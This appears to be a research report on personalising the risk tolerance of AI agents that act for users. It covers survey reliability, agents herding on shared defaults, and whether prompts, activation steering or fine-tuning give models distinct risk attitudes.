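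The recommended portfolio also depends on which adviser a client chooses. Boreiko and Massarotti invented a conservative, a moderate and an aggressive client and submitted all three to each of their 53 advisers. On average, the advisers recommended 35% equities for the conservative client, 56% for the moderate one and 73% for the aggressive one. But recommendations for the conservative client ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The client's profile explained only 28% of the variation across all the recommendations, and much of the rest came from differences between advisers, such as whether they specialised in equities or bonds. If all these clients moved to agents running on one model, those differences between advisers would disappear, even if the new agents distinguished perfectly between the three profiles.

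Robo-advisers offer standardised portfolios because individual ones would cost too much, according to a CFA Institute (2019) summary of research. That reason is weaker for an AI agent, because storing a different risk setting for each user costs almost nothing. The number of distinct agents is therefore likely to be limited more by how well the developer can measure users' risk preferences than by how many settings it offers.

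A developer could also make agents more varied by asking about users' circumstances. Scherer and Lehner criticize robo-advisers for placing every client on the same range of portfolios, much as in Tobin's model, and ignoring what else the client owns or earns. They describe a young government employee whose future salary is as safe as a government bond and makes up 90% of her wealth. Even if she is very risk averse, she could reasonably put all her savings in shares, because they are only a tenth of her wealth. Someone with the same attitude to risk but an insecure job might need a very different portfolio.

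### When half the users share a threshold

Grouping users into classes creates sudden jumps in decisions with only two answers. The earlier example compared one shared threshold with thresholds spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.80. Suppose that range is instead split into five equal bands, one for each class, and each class gets the threshold in the middle of its band. 5% of users have a threshold of 0.53, 20% have 0.59, 50% have 0.65, 20% have 0.71 and 5% have 0.77. If the agents' shared estimate of the chance of success rises from 0.64 to 0.66, half of them change their answer at once.

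| Thresholds | Agents that switch to accepting |
| --- | --- |
| One default at 0.65 | 100% |
| Five classes | 50% |
| Bell curve with the same average and spread as the classes | 15% |
| Spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.80 | 7% |

The even spread gives 7% because the rise covers 0.02 of a range 0.30 wide. The five thresholds have a standard deviation of about 0.054, so under the bell curve the rise extends 0.19 standard deviations either side of the average, which contains about 15% of users. With the German shares instead of these round numbers, 42% of agents would switch.

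This rise happens to cross the threshold that the most users share. A rise from 0.66 to 0.68 would not cause any agent in the five classes to switch. If a rise of 0.02 is equally likely to start anywhere between 0.50 and 0.80, it has about a 7% chance of crossing any particular user's threshold, whether or not other users share it. Grouping therefore doesn't change the average number of agents that switch, but it makes more of them switch at the same time. With the five classes, two-thirds of such rises cause no agents to switch, and about one in fifteen causes half of all users' agents to switch at once.

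Small differences between the agents' estimates would make the jump smaller. If each agent's estimate also had a private error with a standard deviation of 0.01, some agents in the middle class would accept before the rise and some would still refuse after it, so about 34% of all users' agents would switch instead of 50%.

The effective number of agents counts how many kinds of agent there are, not how independently they decide. Suppose again that the shared estimate for each new bet is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.80, and that users are divided among the five thresholds according to the German shares, with the boldest at 0.53. Agents in the same class always decide alike, while agents in different classes have an average correlation of 0.52 because they still act on the same estimate. The average correlation across all pairs of users is 0.66, compared with 1 under a single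 default and 0.47 if thresholds were spread evenly over the whole range. By the earlier formula for averages, a large population with this correlation is roughly equivalent to 1.5 independent agents, even though it contains 3.4 effective kinds.

### Allowing for error in the answers

So far, every user's answer has counted as accurate. SOEP's *Risk Aversion*, a guide to the survey's questions, reports that 607 people answered the general question twice, 30 to 49 days apart, and that their two answers correlated at 0.60. Tolerance for risk probably changes little in that time, so this is a reasonable estimate of the question's reliability. The figure is close to the average of 0.61 that Bagaïni and colleagues found for self-descriptions.

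Coarse classes give little protection from this much error. If answers follow a bell curve with a retest correlation of 0.60, about 44% of users would fall in the same class when asked again a month later, compared with 29% if their two answers were unrelated. The five classes keep most of the noise that, as Clatterbuck and colleagues rightly say, a finely calibrated model would fit. Differences between the classes account for 93% of the variation in the German answers, which includes the random error.

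A better protection is to pull each estimate towards the average. Someone who answers 9 probably has a high tolerance for risk, but is also more likely than not to have been in an unusually bold mood or to have read the question in an unusual way. The best linear estimate of that person's lasting tolerance is:

estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

The German average was 4.46, so at a reliability of 0.60 an answer of 9 becomes 4.46 + 0.60 × 4.54 ≈ 7.2, and an answer of 0 becomes about 1.8.

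This adjustment makes users look more alike than they are. The formula multiplies the spread of the scores by the reliability. But random error had stretched that spread to begin with. Reliability is the true variance divided by the variance of the scores, so the scores have a standard deviation equal to the true one divided by the square root of the reliability. Putting the two steps together gives:

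spread of estimates = √reliability × true spread

The estimates have 78% of the true spread at a reliability of 0.61, but only half at 0.25, the average for behavioural tasks such as lotteries.

The effect on the five classes is larger than these percentages suggest. If the developer adjusts each German answer, rounds it to the nearest whole number and then assigns a class, both extreme classes end up empty. The default class grows from 42% to 67% of users, while the adjacent cautious and bold classes hold 22% and 11%. The effective number of agents falls from 3.4 to 1.9.

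The developer could instead leave people in their original classes and make the agents in those classes less extreme. In the threshold example, the outer thresholds would move from 0.53 and 0.77 to about 0.58 and 0.72. The effective number would stay the same, but the agents would behave more similarly. Either way, an agent that accounts for its uncertainty about the user stays closer to the default.

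Reliability concerns how well an answer reflects a person's lasting answer to the same question. A developer may care more about how the person behaves, and the same reasoning then uses the correlation between score and behaviour:

spread of predictions = correlation × spread of the behaviour

If a score correlates at 0.1 with the behaviour the agent should match, the best linear predictions from it vary only a tenth as much as the behaviour does. Correlations this low are realistic, since self-descriptions and reported habits correlate no more strongly than that on average.

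The bell-curve thresholds show how quickly variety disappears. When the shared estimate rises from 0.64 to 0.66, these are the shares of agents that switch:

| What the developer knows about each user's threshold | Agents that switch |
| --- | --- |
| The exact threshold | 15% |
| A score with a reliability of 0.61 | 19% |
| A score with a reliability of 0.25 | 29% |
| A score with a correlation of 0.1 | 94% |

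Relying on a good self-description removes little of the variety among agents if the aim is to match what people consistently say about themselves over time. With a correlation of 0.1, the agents would behave almost as if they shared one default, even though the developer had questioned every user and applied the best linear formula to the answers.

### Variety that comes from noise

A developer who skips the adjustment gets more varied agents from the same answers, but some of that variety does not reflect real differences between users. Unadjusted scores have 1.28 times the true spread when reliability is 0.61, and twice the true spread when it is 0.25.

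The next table compares the methods by the spread of the agents' settings and by their typical error, which is the root-mean-square gap between an agent's setting and its user's true tolerance. Both are multiples of the spread of users' true tolerances.

| Method | Spread at 0.25 | Error at 0.25 | Spread at 0.61 | Error at 0.61 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average default for everyone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
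| Scores at face value | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| Scores pulled towards the average | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

With a lottery task of average reliability, face-value scores produce agents that vary four times as much as those based on adjusted scores, but the typical user's agent is twice as far from the right setting. The average default would suit that user better. This is true whenever reliability is below 0.5, because random error then varies more than people's real tolerance does. At a reliability of 0.61, face-value scores improve on the default, but by less than adjusted scores do.

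A developer who wants less herding could therefore appear to succeed by using a worse test, which would harm the users with the least accurate scores. In the five-class scheme, someone who belongs in the default class but carelessly answers 10 would get an agent that gets them to the airport an hour before the flight.

Differences between agents are weak evidence that elicitation has worked. A developer can check whether the differences are real by giving a sample of users the questionnaire again after a few weeks and comparing the new settings with the old ones. Real differences should mostly persist, so a low correlation between the two sets of settings would mean that much of the apparent variety was noise from the questionnaire.

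Better measurement increases variety without this cost. If the errors are independent each time, averaging k answers changes the reliability from r to:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Asking the general question on three separate occasions would raise its reliability from 0.60 to 0.82, and the adjusted estimates would then have 90% of the true spread instead of 77%. Repetition may be more necessary for questions about one area of life. In SOEP's guide, the question about financial risks had a retest correlation of only 0.48, though the sample was just 120 people. At that reliability, adjusted estimates would have about 69% of the true spread with one answer and about 86% with three. Neither repetition nor a retest would reveal errors that a person makes every time, such as always choosing high numbers.

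## Do a user's past choices tell an agent more than stated preferences?

An agent that sees a user's past choices predicts the user's new choices slightly better than an agent that reads the user's own instructions. Neither does much better than an agent that knows nothing about the user. An agent can also misread past choices, because a user who avoids risks may dislike risk or expect bad results.

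### Thirteen choices between lotteries

In a 2026 experiment, 267 people each made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's new choices twice, once from the old choices and once from the instructions. Participants knew that Claude would affect their pay, so they had a reason to write carefully.

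| What Claude knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 65% |
| Choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| Instructions written by the person | 71% |
| Instructions written by Claude from the 13 old choices | 73% |
| All 13 old choices | 74% |

A standard economic model predicted the new choices about as well as Claude did (75% correct versus 74%, not a significant difference). The researchers estimated each person's γ from the 13 old choices, allowing for some randomness, and used it to predict the new ones. The model and Claude agreed on 80% of predictions. A developer with this kind of data may not need a language model to interpret it.

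The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a choice in 13. Past choices predicted better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. On average, two choices on harder questions were enough to match the instructions, and each further choice helped less.

The 65% baseline required no personal information, since a model can recognise an obviously better lottery or guess what most people prefer. Personal information added six to nine percentage points, or about one more correct prediction for every 13 choices. Holt and Laury's repeated lists showed that people often choose differently when they face the same lotteries twice, so perfect accuracy was not possible.

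The old and new choices were also of the same kind, which gives past choices an advantage over stated preferences as a predictor. The experiment does not show whether lottery choices would help an agent buy insurance or book flights, and there is reason to doubt that they would, because different measures of risk tolerance agree only weakly.

### Why the instructions fell short

People seem to have left useful information out of their instructions. When Claude wrote instructions from the same 13 choices, predictions based on its instructions were about as accurate as predictions based on the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people. A developer could therefore let an agent draft instructions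 from a user's past choices and ask the user to correct them.

Instructions worked worst for people whose choices don't fit a single γ. Suppose someone prefers a sure £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so anyone who maximises expected utility should prefer the same prize both times. Under the utility formula used for Thoma's lottery, the first preference implies a γ above about 0.22, and the second implies a γ below that. The economist Maurice Allais described this kind of inconsistency in 1953.

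The 13 old choices could reveal up to four such patterns, including reversed ones. A quarter of participants showed none, and 23% showed three or four. The researchers' regression implies these accuracies:

| Allais-type patterns | Predicted from choices | Predicted from instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 77% |
| Four | 68% | 61% |

The researchers suggest that people with several of these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Someone with a steady γ only has to explain how much risk is too much, while the person in the example would also have to explain why certainty matters so much.

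Participants could not reliably tell which method suited them. Each chose one of the two agents to act for them, and among those for whom the agents' accuracy differed, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most people (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the poor choices came mainly from mistaken expectations. Letting users decide whether to write instructions or share past choices would probably not improve their agents much.

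The main results were similar when the researchers replaced Claude with GPT-5.4. GPT was worse at writing instructions, and its predictions were 71% accurate with its own instructions and 74% accurate with Claude's. When the models were given both a person's instructions and their past choices, and the two pointed to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT 49%. So two agents with the same information about a user could choose differently because their developers trained them differently.

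### Accuracy is not variety

The experiment measured how accurately the agents predicted each person's choices, but the researchers did not report how much the agents' choices varied between people. Accuracy says little about this. Suppose 65% of users would choose lottery A and 35% lottery B. Agents that know nothing about their users all choose A and are right 65% of the time. Agents that are right 74% of the time could behave in very different ways:

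| Agents | Share choosing B | Chance that two agents differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No information, 65% accurate | 0% | 0% |
| 74% accurate, B only for users who want it | 9% | 16% |
| 74% accurate, B for everyone who wants it and some who don't | 61% | 48% |

Two users chosen at random would differ 46% of the time. An agent that always picks its user's most likely choice departs from the majority only when it has good evidence that its user would, so when it has little information it will tend to behave like the agents in the second row. Accurate agents can therefore be much more alike than their users. The researchers could check this with their existing data by testing whether two people's agents agree more often than the two people do.

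### What models learn from choices

An experiment with real people cannot show how much of the error is the model's fault, because nobody knows the participants' true preferences. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, solved this problem by simulating users. Each simulated user divides a budget between two assets, exactly one of which will pay out, with equal chances. The user has a known γ and a known level of disappointment aversion, β, which gives extra weight to the worse outcome:

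weight on the worse outcome = (1 + β) / (2 + β)

At β = 0, the user weights the worse outcome at its true probability of 50%, and at β = 0.9, the user treats it as if it had a 66% chance.

In the paper's 2026 version, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude were given up to 125 of a user's past choices and recommended how to divide 25 new budgets. Without any past choices, GPT maximised the expected return, so its default was risk neutral. For a fairly typical user with a γ of 0.45 and a β of 0.1, five choices brought GPT's recommendations within 5% of the best ones, and 125 choices were no better.

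GPT learned γ reasonably well but mostly failed to learn β. For the typical user, the β implied by its recommendations stayed close to zero no matter how many choices it was given. Claude and three standard machine-learning methods learned both for most types of user, so the choices contained the necessary information. If all agents ran on a model with GPT's weakness, they could differ in γ, but users who differed only in β, their dislike of disappointment, would get much the same agent.

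Showing GPT a single past choice could be worse than showing it none. GPT sometimes copied the choice so closely that it put nearly the whole budget into the more expensive asset. Both assets were equally likely to pay, so the same money in the cheaper one would have given the same chance of a larger payout.

Other systems don't assume a particular utility formula. *A Robo-Advisor System* (Chen and Liu, 2024) describes an automated adviser that asks users to compare gambles, such as a 1% chance of $500,000 and a 50% chance of $5,000. Many utility functions may fit the answers, and the adviser can adopt a pessimistic, an optimistic or a neutral one. This choice matters more when a user has answered fewer questions. If the developer makes it once for everybody, the users' agents again partly share a default.

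### When to ask again

Learning from choices takes the user's time. Alsabah and colleagues model an adviser that must decide each month whether to invest using its current estimate of a client's risk aversion or ask her to choose a portfolio. They put the cost of asking at 0.08% of the average client's investment, the value of an hour's work. The adviser asks a fixed number of times in each of three market conditions, averages the risk aversion implied by the answers, and then stops asking. More requests reduce the client's early rewards but improve later decisions.

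In the simulations, five requests per market condition were enough for the adviser to do almost as well, within two years, as one that had known the client's preferences from the start. It still had not learned them exactly. The model's scale runs from 2.2, for a client who wants only shares, to 8.3, for one who wants 20% in shares, and a client's choices can stray up to 3 points either side of the true value. Averaging five choices would leave a typical error of about 0.8 for a client in the middle of the scale. Errors of that size evidently made little difference in this model. According to one of the paper's worst-case formulas, the adviser would need about 25,000 answers in each market condition to be 95% sure of finding the right value to the nearest 0.1.

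Asking often can make the answers less accurate if recent events sway the client. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, model a client whose true risk aversion changes with age, personal circumstances and the state of the economy. What she tells the adviser also depends on recent returns:

reported γ = true γ × e^(−b × average surprise)

The average surprise is the average amount by which monthly returns have exceeded expectations since the last contact, and b measures how strongly this sways the client. Suppose b is 4 and the market's yearly volatility is 20%. If returns since the last contact have been one standard deviation worse than expected, a client who reports every month will overstate her γ by 26%. The overstatement falls to 14% with quarterly contact and 7% with yearly contact, because good and bad months partly cancel out.

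But if a client reports only once a year, her adviser may not learn for months that she has lost her job. In the paper's example, a client's risk aversion has a 5% chance each month of changing for personal reasons. An approximate formula puts the adviser's average error in estimating her risk tolerance at about 18% with monthly or yearly contact, but 12% with contact every four months.

Recent returns also sway all clients in the same direction. After the bad quarter in the example, everyone would report a γ 14% too high, and agents that acted on these reports would all cut their shareholdings by about 12%. Contacting clients in different months would spread out these sales. Capponi and colleagues report that Wealthfront allows only one change of risk score a month and discourages more than three a year.

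Even accurate reports could make agents sell together, because people tend to become more cautious in recessions. Capponi and colleagues suggest keeping the share of each portfolio held in stocks steady through the business cycle, since stocks tend to offer a better return for their risk in a recession. This would override some real changes in clients' preferences, but it would remove one cause of simultaneous selling.

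### Pessimism or caution?

Alsabah and colleagues assume that each portfolio a client might choose corresponds to exactly one level of risk aversion. This works only if the adviser knows what the client believes about the market. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues explain in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* that standard theory allows two reasons for different attitudes to risk: people may value extra money differently or hold different beliefs.

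Suppose a client keeps 39% of her savings in shares. An adviser that expects shares to beat cash by 5% a year, with a volatility of 18%, would infer from Merton's formula that her risk aversion, γ, is 4. But if she expects only 2.5%, her γ is 2. An agent with γ = 4 and the adviser's forecast would reproduce her portfolio, so she might not notice the error. If she delegated because she trusts the adviser's forecasts more than her own, however, she should have 77% in shares.

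Yu, Wang and Dong (2020) run into this problem in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*. Their method infers risk tolerance from portfolio holdings and market prices. They tested it on portfolios generated with a known risk tolerance, and it recovered that number almost perfectly. But the test portfolios were generated using the same market-based estimates of expected returns that the method uses, so the test cannot show what happens when an investor disagrees with those estimates. If an investor held few shares because they expected low returns, the method would attribute the small holding to low risk tolerance.

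This confusion makes agents fit their users less well, but it can preserve variety. In the earlier example of decisions with only two answers, agents fitted to risk attitude alone had switching points with a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.13 for people deciding for themselves. Past choices reveal people's actual switching points, so agents that copied them could keep the full 0.13. But these agents would also treat opinions as fixed traits, so a user who avoided one airline because she thought it unreliable could end up with an agent that was too cautious about every airline. Copied opinions also wouldn't make investment agents trade at different times, because each agent would still respond to the same changing forecast.

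The lottery experiment largely avoided the problem by stating the odds. If people know that a loss has a 3% chance but act as if it had a 7% chance, they must be giving it extra weight. Outside the laboratory, they may just have the odds wrong. An agent should correct a mistake about the odds but perhaps respect a strong dislike of a possible loss. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan et al., 2013) found that distorted probabilities, as well as ordinary risk aversion, help explain which insurance deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays) people choose.

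When a choice involves a single event that either happens or doesn't, the two explanations usually predict the same behaviour. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, propose a way to separate them using choices about two possible losses. Suppose each loss has a 9.1% chance. A customer who misjudges the odds might treat each as 15% likely, whatever the deductibles. Under the weighting theory they test, whichever loss would cost the customer more gets a weight of 15% and the other only 4%, which gives the customer a reason to choose equal deductibles.

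In their simulation of 5,000 customers, the two deductibles correlated at 0.70 under probability weighting and 0.05 under mistaken beliefs. An agent could look for this pattern in a user's insurance policies, though people might also choose equal deductibles out of habit.

A simpler solution is to ask the investor what return she expects. If the investor with 39% in shares says 2.5%, the adviser can work out that her γ is 2. But the Vanguard clients in Giglio and colleagues' survey acted only weakly on their stated forecasts, so estimates that rely on such answers would contain considerable error.

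### What the choices leave out

A fallback can make people look less risk averse than they are. Suppose a freelancer can take a job paying £100 or spend the day on a pitch with an even chance of earning £300. If the pitch fails, she can still earn £60 from other work. With a risk aversion (γ) of 0.5, she values the pitch at £157 and chooses it over the job. Without the other work, she would value it at only £75. An agent that didn't know about the fallback would conclude that her γ was below 0.37. *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) proves more generally that when people may have fallbacks an observer can't see, their choices reveal only a lower limit on their risk aversion.

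Unseen limits on choice can instead make people look more risk averse than they are. Someone who buys insurance with a low deductible may never have considered a higher one. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) allows for this and finds that insurance data are consistent with much lower risk aversion than many standard models imply. A delegated agent has an advantage over researchers here because it can record which options it showed the user before each choice.

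## Does an AI model act on the risk tolerance it is given?

Written instructions would be an unreliable way to give an agent a user's risk tolerance, even if the developer knew that tolerance exactly. Most tested models become bolder or more cautious when prompted to, but often in large jumps, so users with different tolerances can end up with agents that behave much the same way. Adjusting a model's internal activity or training it further gives finer control, although most of the evidence comes from small or older models.

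### Models without instructions

Different models have different default risk attitudes. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B each answer Charles Schwab's investor questionnaire 100 times. On the five questions about risk, where a higher score means more tolerance, GPT averaged 24.7, Gemini 20.0 and Llama 19.7. Gemini gave nearly the same answers every time, while GPT's varied most. These models are now old, but newer ones may also differ. If so, a company that replaced the model behind its agents could change the default risk attitude of every user's agent at once.

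Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared a model's default behaviour with people's in a foraging game in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*. Players choose one of nine locations, and location L pays L² points. A predator attacks more often at higher-numbered locations, and each attack costs 10 points. Players learn the danger from experience over 120 rounds. The researchers modelled each player as valuing a gain of x points at x^θ, and estimated θ for each player. θ is 1 for a risk-neutral player and lower for a more cautious one. For gains, this matches the utility formula used for Thoma's lottery, with γ = 1 − θ.

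The average θ was 0.65 among 100 agents on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.74 among 764 people. The standard deviation was 0.19 among the agents and 0.33 among the people, but even 0.19 overstates how much the agents differed. They were copies of one model with essentially the same instructions, so the differences between them came from luck in the game, randomness in their answers and errors in the estimates. If people's estimates are equally noisy, the standard deviation of lasting differences is √(0.33² − 0.19²) ≈ 0.27 among people and close to zero among the agents.

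Some models don't have a steady default risk tolerance. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) had six small models choose between randomly generated lotteries, then looked for the utility formula that best predicted each model's choices. The best formula predicted 94% of choices by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but only 60% of those by a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

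### Setting risk tolerance in words

Simple labels can greatly change how a model answers a risk questionnaire. When Cho and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking individual, its average scores were 11, 22 and 39, respectively. The other two models scored within five points of GPT-4o under each label. But a questionnaire only measures how a model describes its choices, and three labels can create at most three kinds of agent.

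Okada and colleagues tested eight descriptions, or personas, in the foraging game, with 50 agents for each. None of the personas mentioned the game.

| Persona, in brief | Average θ |
| --- | --- |
| Avoids risk and takes the sure option | 0.00 |
| Prefers to avoid risk and leans towards the safer option | 0.00 |
| Wants the highest average payoff | 0.33 |
| Takes a risk when the reward clearly justifies it | 0.57 |
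| Weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| Finds risk worthwhile and leans towards the bolder option | 1.40 |
| Finds moderate risks worthwhile and leans towards the bolder option | 1.43 |
| Goes for the bold, high-reward option | 1.46 |

The personas changed behaviour in roughly the intended order, but several produced nearly identical agents. With either of the first two, every agent stayed at the safest location in every round, even though one was worded more strongly. The last three are also close together, although the researchers' scale stopped at 1.5, which may have hidden some differences. The persona seeking the highest average payoff should have had a θ of 1, but it made agents more cautious than they were with no persona at all.

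Five of these personas form a scale from very cautious to very bold, similar to the five risk classes that Clatterbuck and colleagues propose. If a developer assigned them to users according to the German survey answers, the two cautious classes would behave identically and the two bold ones almost identically, so the effective number of agents would fall from 3.4 to about 2.8. The agents would also fit many users badly. About 37% of users would get an agent that refused every avoidable risk in the game, but fewer than 8% of the people who played it had estimates at the bottom of the scale.

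A wide spread can hide this lack of variety. In a later experiment, 800 agents used only three of the personas, and half shared the same bold one. The agents' average locations still had a standard deviation of 1.89, compared with 1.36 among people.

Small changes in wording can also have very uneven effects. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered 40 agents on Llama 3.3 70B a choice between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of a prize or nothing. Without a persona, the agents began to gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens, which implies a γ of about 0.24. Describing them as "barely" risk-taking had no effect, but when they were described as "slightly" risk-taking, they began to gamble for a prize of 20 to 25 tokens. No reasonable attitude to risk explains this, because even a winner would get less than the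 certain 50 tokens.

A risk setting that jumps like this cannot create many distinct agents. Suppose a thousand users want agents whose switching points are spread evenly from 75 to 125 tokens. If each agent matched its user, about 200 would start to gamble when the prize rose from 95 to 105. But if the only available switching points were 125 and about 22, 125 would be the closest for every user, so all thousand agents would refuse until the prize reached 125 tokens and then switch together.

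Newer models can also change their choices abruptly when told to be slightly more risk averse. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, asked models to choose between a fund of American shares and US Treasuries. They told the models to be more risk averse by 1%, 2%, 3% and so on, and recorded the probability of each answer. The probabilities changed abruptly for both Gemma 2 9B, a small model, and GPT-5.5.

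In Thoma's lottery, an agent that followed its γ exactly would also switch all at once as γ rose, so an abrupt change in a single choice is not necessarily a fault. The Llama experiment is stronger evidence of a problem because it covered many prizes and the switching point itself jumped. Testing GPT-5.5 on a range of gambles at each setting would show whether its users could have distinct agents.

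Developers could also show the model examples of the choices it should make. Fan and colleagues gave Llama six examples with written reasoning and varied how many were risky, from none to all six. The switching point barely moved, staying between 97 and 101 tokens. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, up to 40 examples did not help small models match a target risk attitude. Newer models may learn better from examples, as GPT-5 did with Kim, Kovach and colleagues' simulated users.

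### Adjusting the model's internal activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A developer can change these numbers while the model is working, without changing the prompt or retraining the model. One method, feature steering, has four steps:

1. Train a small additional network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Many of these entries, or features, correspond to recognisable concepts.
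2. Find a feature that responds to text about caution or risk.
3. Add that feature's pattern to the activations while the model reads the user's question: new activations = old activations + strength × feature pattern.
4. Let the remaining layers produce the answer.

As Chen and colleagues strengthened a feature labelled "avoidance and caution in various contexts", Gemma's probability of choosing Treasuries rose smoothly. Fan and colleagues strengthened two features related to risk-taking in Llama. A moderate setting moved the switching point from about 125 tokens to 75, and a stronger one to between 65 and 70. Both are bold but reasonable levels of risk-taking that the words "barely" and "slightly" had skipped.

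Fan and colleagues also tried a simpler method that doesn't need a sparse autoencoder. They recorded Llama's activations while it made lottery choices, then fitted a probe, a formula that predicts from the activations whether the model will gamble or play safe. The probe's weights define a direction in the activations. Adding more of that direction makes the model bolder, and subtracting it makes the model more cautious.

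By searching for the right strength, the researchers could place the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens. At a switching point of 150 tokens, an error of that size changes the implied γ by less than 0.01. At least in this lottery, a developer could give different agents to users whose risk tolerances differ only slightly.

Not all of that range is useful. Below 50 tokens, the agent again accepts a gamble that cannot beat the sure sum. At the upper end, a switching point of 200 tokens corresponds to a γ of 0.5. A γ of 0.68, the lower end of the typical range for Holt and Laury's participants at the highest real stakes, would require a switching point of about 436 tokens.

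It is also unclear whether one setting would work across different decisions. Chen and colleagues found that a strength they chose for one investment question had nearly the same effect when they reworded the question. But they warn that the raw strength has no common scale across applications, so an agent that both invests and books flights might need a separate adjustment for each.

Llama mostly gambled when the prize was large, so Fan and colleagues' probe may have partly learned to detect an attractive prize instead of a willingness to take risks. Testing the same settings on lotteries with different odds and sure sums would help separate the two.

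### Training on risk questions

Further training can also change a model's risk attitude. Wang and colleagues generated pairs of lotteries and used a target utility formula, with a little randomness, to choose between them. They then trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on these choices. One method, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to reproduce the target choice. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), teaches it to favour the target choice over the rejected one more strongly than the original model did.

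On new lotteries, models trained with DPO matched the target's choices 85–98% of the time, compared with 58–97% for supervised fine-tuning. The targets chose with some randomness, so in one case even the target formula could predict only 94% of the choices.

High accuracy does not prove that training can separate users with similar tolerances. The targets included γ values of 0.71 and 1, but users with those two values would often make the same choice. In one of the paper's sample questions, the first option is an even chance of $100 or $200, and the second is a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. Both users would choose the first. A better test would use only lotteries on which the two users disagree.

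The training carried over only partly to other decisions. When the researchers offered four lotteries instead of two, the DPO models matched the target 71–94% of the time. On a questionnaire given to some of the models, the trained models differed most in their willingness to take financial risks, and much less on health, recreation, ethics and social life. A developer who trained an agent on lotteries therefore could not assume that it would show the same risk tolerance when booking flights.

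### Who can use each method

| Method | What the developer needs | Control in these experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written instructions | Permission to send the model text | Large jumps, with several personas producing similar agents |
| Feature steering | Access to activations and a sparse autoencoder for that model | Gradual changes |
| Probe steering | Access to activations and hundreds of example choices | Average error of about 2 tokens in one lottery |
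| Further training | Access to the weights, or a training service | 85–98% match on new lotteries with DPO |

Both kinds of steering leave the model's weights unchanged, but a developer normally needs a copy of those weights to alter the model's activations. Fan and colleagues could steer Llama's features through a service run by the company Goodfire, but Llama's weights are public. Most companies build their agents on GPT, Claude or Gemini. They can write instructions for these models, but they can use the finer steering methods only if the model's owner offers them.

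A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the risk attitude outside the model. The model would estimate the odds and payoffs of each option, and ordinary software would apply the user's γ to select one. This would work with any model and allow a separate setting for each user. It suits decisions with a clear list of options, such as how much to hold in shares. In a longer task, though, a model may take many small risks that never pass through the software, such as relying on an old timetable without checking it.

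### Side effects

An instruction about risk can change judgements that have nothing to do with risk. Chen and colleagues asked Gemma to choose between two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. Every user, cautious or bold, should prefer the first. But Gemma chose the second once the instruction to be more risk averse was strong enough. When they told it to be less risk averse, it gave a wrong answer about how interest rates affect bond prices. Steering the caution feature directly caused neither mistake at any strength they tested.

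The model's activations suggest a reason. In the choice between shares and Treasuries, the instruction affected features related to risk aversion most, but it also affected features related to another financial topic about half as much. Agents given the same wording for all cautious users could therefore all make the same new mistake. Feature steering can also go wrong. Fan and colleagues warn that strengthening a feature too much can activate unrelated ones or make the model produce nonsense.

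Auctions provide another test in which risk attitude shouldn't matter. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, studied auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Suppose it is worth $30 and the highest rival bid is $27. A bid of $30 wins and gains you $3, while a "cautious" bid of $25 loses the item. Bidding low never reduces the price a winner pays, so it offers no protection.

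Across four models, a risk-averse persona increased the average distance between the bid and the item's value from $3.20 to $4.71. The increase was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not in a stricter test that accounted for the small number of models. All four were older or smaller, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. More capable models bid close to the right amount without help, so they may be less easily misled.

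Risk labels can also change an agent's plans in ways the user did not ask for. In Cho and colleagues' questionnaire, the risk-seeking label cut Gemini's score for investment horizon from 18 to 10, meaning it planned to invest for a shorter time. GPT planned to invest for longer with the risk-seeking label than with the risk-averse one.

Other facts about a user can change a model's risk attitude. Llama's risk score averaged 7 when Cho and colleagues told it that its wealth was below average, and 31 when they told it that its wealth was above average. They varied one characteristic at a time, so their results do not show what a model would do for a wealthy user who asked for caution.

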